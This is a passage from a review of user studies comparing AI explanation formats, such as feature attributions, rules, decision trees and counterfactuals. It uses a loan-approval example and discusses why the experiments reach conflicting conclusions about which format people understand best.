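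On the statements that the explanation settled, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Random guessing would give 33%. People did much worse on the statements that the explanation left open. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements each person judged, but people chose it fewer than two times on average. Even with the counterfactual, which did best on these statements, only 39% of people recognised that the explanation left the question open.

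When people judged these statements using the bar chart or the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were significantly more confident than those who realised they couldn't. In the experiment on house prices, most readers of SHAP charts made a similar mistake about the direction of a feature's effect.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most likely to mislead them. Their results support this for the map and the bar chart when compared with the counterfactual, but not as a general rule, because people also read too much into the drawing or equation of the model even though it was hard to understand. On the open statements, there was no significant difference between the drawing or equation and the two easier forms, the map and the bar chart. Each form also needed its own statements, so some statements may have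 been harder than others.

People were worse at recognising the limits of explanations when the model was a tree than when it was a logistic regression. They tended to assume that the feature in the tree's first question was the most important one. This can be wrong. In the income-first tree for the loan rule, changing income alone alters the decision for only two of the eight kinds of applicant, while changing debt alone alters it for six.

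One remedy is to show a second explanation that corrects the likely misreading of the first. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a way to design and evaluate such pairs. For the income-first tree, the bank could add a sentence saying that nobody with high debt gets a loan. This would help only if the bank correctly guessed what readers would get wrong and they read both the tree and the sentence.

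### Picking out the features a system used

In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) tried to separate the effect of an explanation's type from the effect of its format. Delaunay divided 280 people into 14 groups of 20. Half the groups judged a person's risk of obesity, and half judged a defendant's risk of reoffending. For each task, one group got no explanation, and the other six each got feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals, shown as either a bar chart or a bulleted list.

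Participants first made their own prediction. They then saw the AI system's prediction and the explanation, ticked the features they thought the system had used, and could revise their prediction. Delaunay scored the ticks by precision, the share of ticked features that appeared in the explanation, and recall, the share of features in the explanation that the participant ticked.

In the obesity task, the median precision was 0.9 with rules, over 0.5 with attributions and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, roughly the same as with no explanation. Delaunay takes this as confirmation that rules are the most effective way to explain how a system works. That conclusion is doubtful because the scoring counts a feature as correct only if the explanation mentions it. For example, C, who has high debt, no income and no guarantor, might read, "With low debt and a guarantor, we would have approved the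 loan." If C ticks debt, guarantor and income, the precision is only two thirds, because the sentence doesn't mention income. Yet the loan program does use income, so C's answer describes the program better than ticking only debt and guarantor, which would get full marks.

Delaunay acknowledges that people who saw counterfactuals added other features because they couldn't tell whether those features mattered. Their low score may reflect a reasonable guess. A high score is also limited evidence of understanding, since people could get one by copying features from the explanation in front of them. Many didn't copy them, perhaps because they distrusted the explanation or expected the system to be more complicated.

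The effect of the format depended on the type of explanation. In the obesity task, people given attributions or rules had higher recall with text, while people given counterfactuals had higher recall with bars. Most researchers show attributions as charts and counterfactuals as text. If Delaunay had done the same, both types would have appeared in the format that led to lower recall, and any difference between them would have been partly due to format.

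### What people say about the forms

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, asked 32 people without technical training what they wanted from explanations. The participants sorted cards showing 12 forms of explanation and background information, for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. Jin and colleagues used the sessions to list the strengths and weaknesses of each form:

| Form | Strength | Weakness | Suitable purpose |
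|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | simple, easy to understand | people may mistake it for cause and effect | checking a decision |
| Decision rules | resemble a human explanation | hard to keep both complete and simple | learning, writing reports |
| Decision tree | shows the process and explains differences | too much information | comparing cases, asking what would change |
| Counterfactual example | shows how two outcomes differ | can confuse people | improving an outcome |

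Their list is useful to a designer who knows what an explanation is for, but less useful for choosing the best form overall. It is also based on opinions of mock-ups. People may think a tree is good for working out what to change, but participants in *Rules or Weights* made few successful changes to wine when they used a tree.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gathered opinions from people who had used explanations to make loan decisions. Twelve participants said rules were useful and easy to understand, eleven said examples of similar applications were easy and quick to compare, and eight found lists of features helpful. One person found the explanation very helpful but hard to trust without knowing the mechanisms behind the AI.

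In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) report the broadest comparison of ratings. They randomly assigned 286 people to one of seven kinds of explanation or to none. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about them. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. Afterwards, participants rated the explanations on 30 items, which gave a total between 30 and 210.

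| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual, in words | 177 |
| Similar cases | 172 |
| Most relevant feature, in words | 170 |
| Table of feature scores | 167 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer, in words | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| No explanation | 158 |
| Table of probabilities | 145 |

The table of probabilities scored significantly lower than every other explanation, and the counterfactual scored significantly higher than no explanation. The difference between the tree and the feature scores was not significant. The probabilities and the experts' votes were similar percentages, but people found the percentages clearer in a sentence than in a table.

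The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how much people trusted the assistant, how many questions they got right, how long they took or how often they followed its advice, good or bad. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects. People rated the counterfactual highly, but the study found no evidence that it helps them make better decisions.

The study also can't show whether any form helps people understand a system, because there was no underlying model for the explanations to describe. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and whenever the assistant was wrong, they wrote one that supported the wrong answer. The ratings therefore measure how plausible the explanations seemed, and people could rate one highly without learning anything true.

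In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues found that people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons. This is consistent with the low rating for the table of probabilities, since people may trust numbers they don't find clear. A loan applicant could find "refusal: 0.83" unhelpful and still assume that a system with such precise output must be accurate.

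Delaunay's results also show that trust can rise without better understanding. In the obesity task, people who saw bars gained more confidence in their predictions than people who read text, although the bars didn't generally help them identify the features. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their precision or recall. Some participants in the groups without explanations commented on how good the explanation was.

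Delaunay suggests that people tend to trust an explanation more when they understand less. Groups of 20 are too small to establish this, and the pattern appeared in only one of the two tasks. The type of explanation alone had no significant effect on how often people changed their prediction to match the system's.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers debated rules and weights before explainable AI existed. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, psychologists found that adding up several pieces of evidence often led to better judgements than informal rules, even when every piece had equal weight. Others found that short, explicit rules could do about as well as a statistical formula when time or information was limited.

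Experiments on AI explanations also conflict over whether rules or weights help people more. The 2018 Anchors paper found that its rules helped people predict a system's output more precisely and with less effort in some tasks. In 2020, Hase and Bansal found that LIME's weights helped more than rules did, though neither form had a clear advantage when participants predicted the output for altered inputs. Their participants were computer science students, so the results might not hold for loan applicants.

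The newer experiments show how such conflicts can arise. This table lists which of the two forms did better on each measure, counting decision trees as rules and feature scores as weights:

| Measure | Better form | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushrooms with the explanation visible | rules | Bin Rawshan and colleagues |
| Predicting wine from memory | weights | Bin Rawshan and colleagues |
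| Changing the answer for wine | weights | Bin Rawshan and colleagues |
| Changing the answer for mushrooms | no significant difference | Bin Rawshan and colleagues |
| Picking out the features, obesity | rules | Delaunay |
| Rated clarity | no significant difference | Silva and colleagues |
| Trust, by questionnaire | no significant difference | Silva and colleagues; Delaunay |

A team that tested people only on mushrooms, with the explanation visible, would recommend rules, while a team that tested people only on wine, from memory, would recommend weights. Both would have reported their results correctly and would be wrong only if they claimed that one form was easier to understand in general.

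Whether people have to remember an explanation matters a great deal in practice but is easy to overlook when designing an experiment. A loan officer can consult a chart on the wall for every application, so the results with a visible explanation are more relevant there. An applicant who read a refusal letter six months ago may have to rely on memory. None of these experiments tested people after a delay that long, and someone might forget the weights by then too.

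The format can also reverse a result, as it did in Delaunay's obesity task. Rago and colleagues had a similar problem, because their text and SHAP charts differed in method as well as format. Researchers usually present each form in its most familiar format, and Xuan and colleagues defend this by arguing that an unfamiliar format could make a good explanation harder to read. This is a sensible way to find out how people respond to the explanations they are likely to meet, but it can't show whether the type of explanation or its format caused a difference in results.

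How these studies selected participants is another reason for caution. Silva and colleagues removed anyone who got any of five questions about the instructions wrong, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed almost half of their recruits. Such tests exclude people who click at random, but also people who find the material difficult. A strict test and a lenient one could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same form.

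Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that ratings of usefulness and ease often don't correlate with tests of understanding, and the comparison of a tree with text for the self-driving car had the same result. So an experiment that relies on ratings and one that relies on predictions can favour different forms without contradicting each other.

### Proofs and and-or graphs

None of these experiments includes a proof path or an and-or graph. The studies of proofs from ontologies compared proofs with other proofs. In the medicine-bottle experiment, viewers saw the robot's planned actions instead of the alternatives in the and-or graph. These results therefore can't show how proof paths or and-or graphs compare with a decision tree, a feature list or a bar chart.

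A small rule like the loan rule would be a good starting point for comparing the forms, because all five can explain it and the right answers are known. Researchers would have to control how much information each group gets. If one group saw the complete and-or graph and another saw only the proof of A's approval through the income, the first group would have an unfair advantage in predicting what happens if A loses the income. Showing the second group both of A's proofs would make that question fair. To predict decisions for all eight kinds of applicant, the second group would also need to see proofs for the other approved applicants and know that no other proofs exist.

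The questions would also have to cover more than one use of an explanation. Someone might easily follow a proof of B's approval but struggle to work out from several failed proofs what C should change. C can read the necessary changes from the graph, but some readers may misunderstand its "or" and think that A fails the rule by having both an income and a guarantor when only one is required. Asking one question about A, first with the graph visible and then with it hidden, would show whether people make that mistake.
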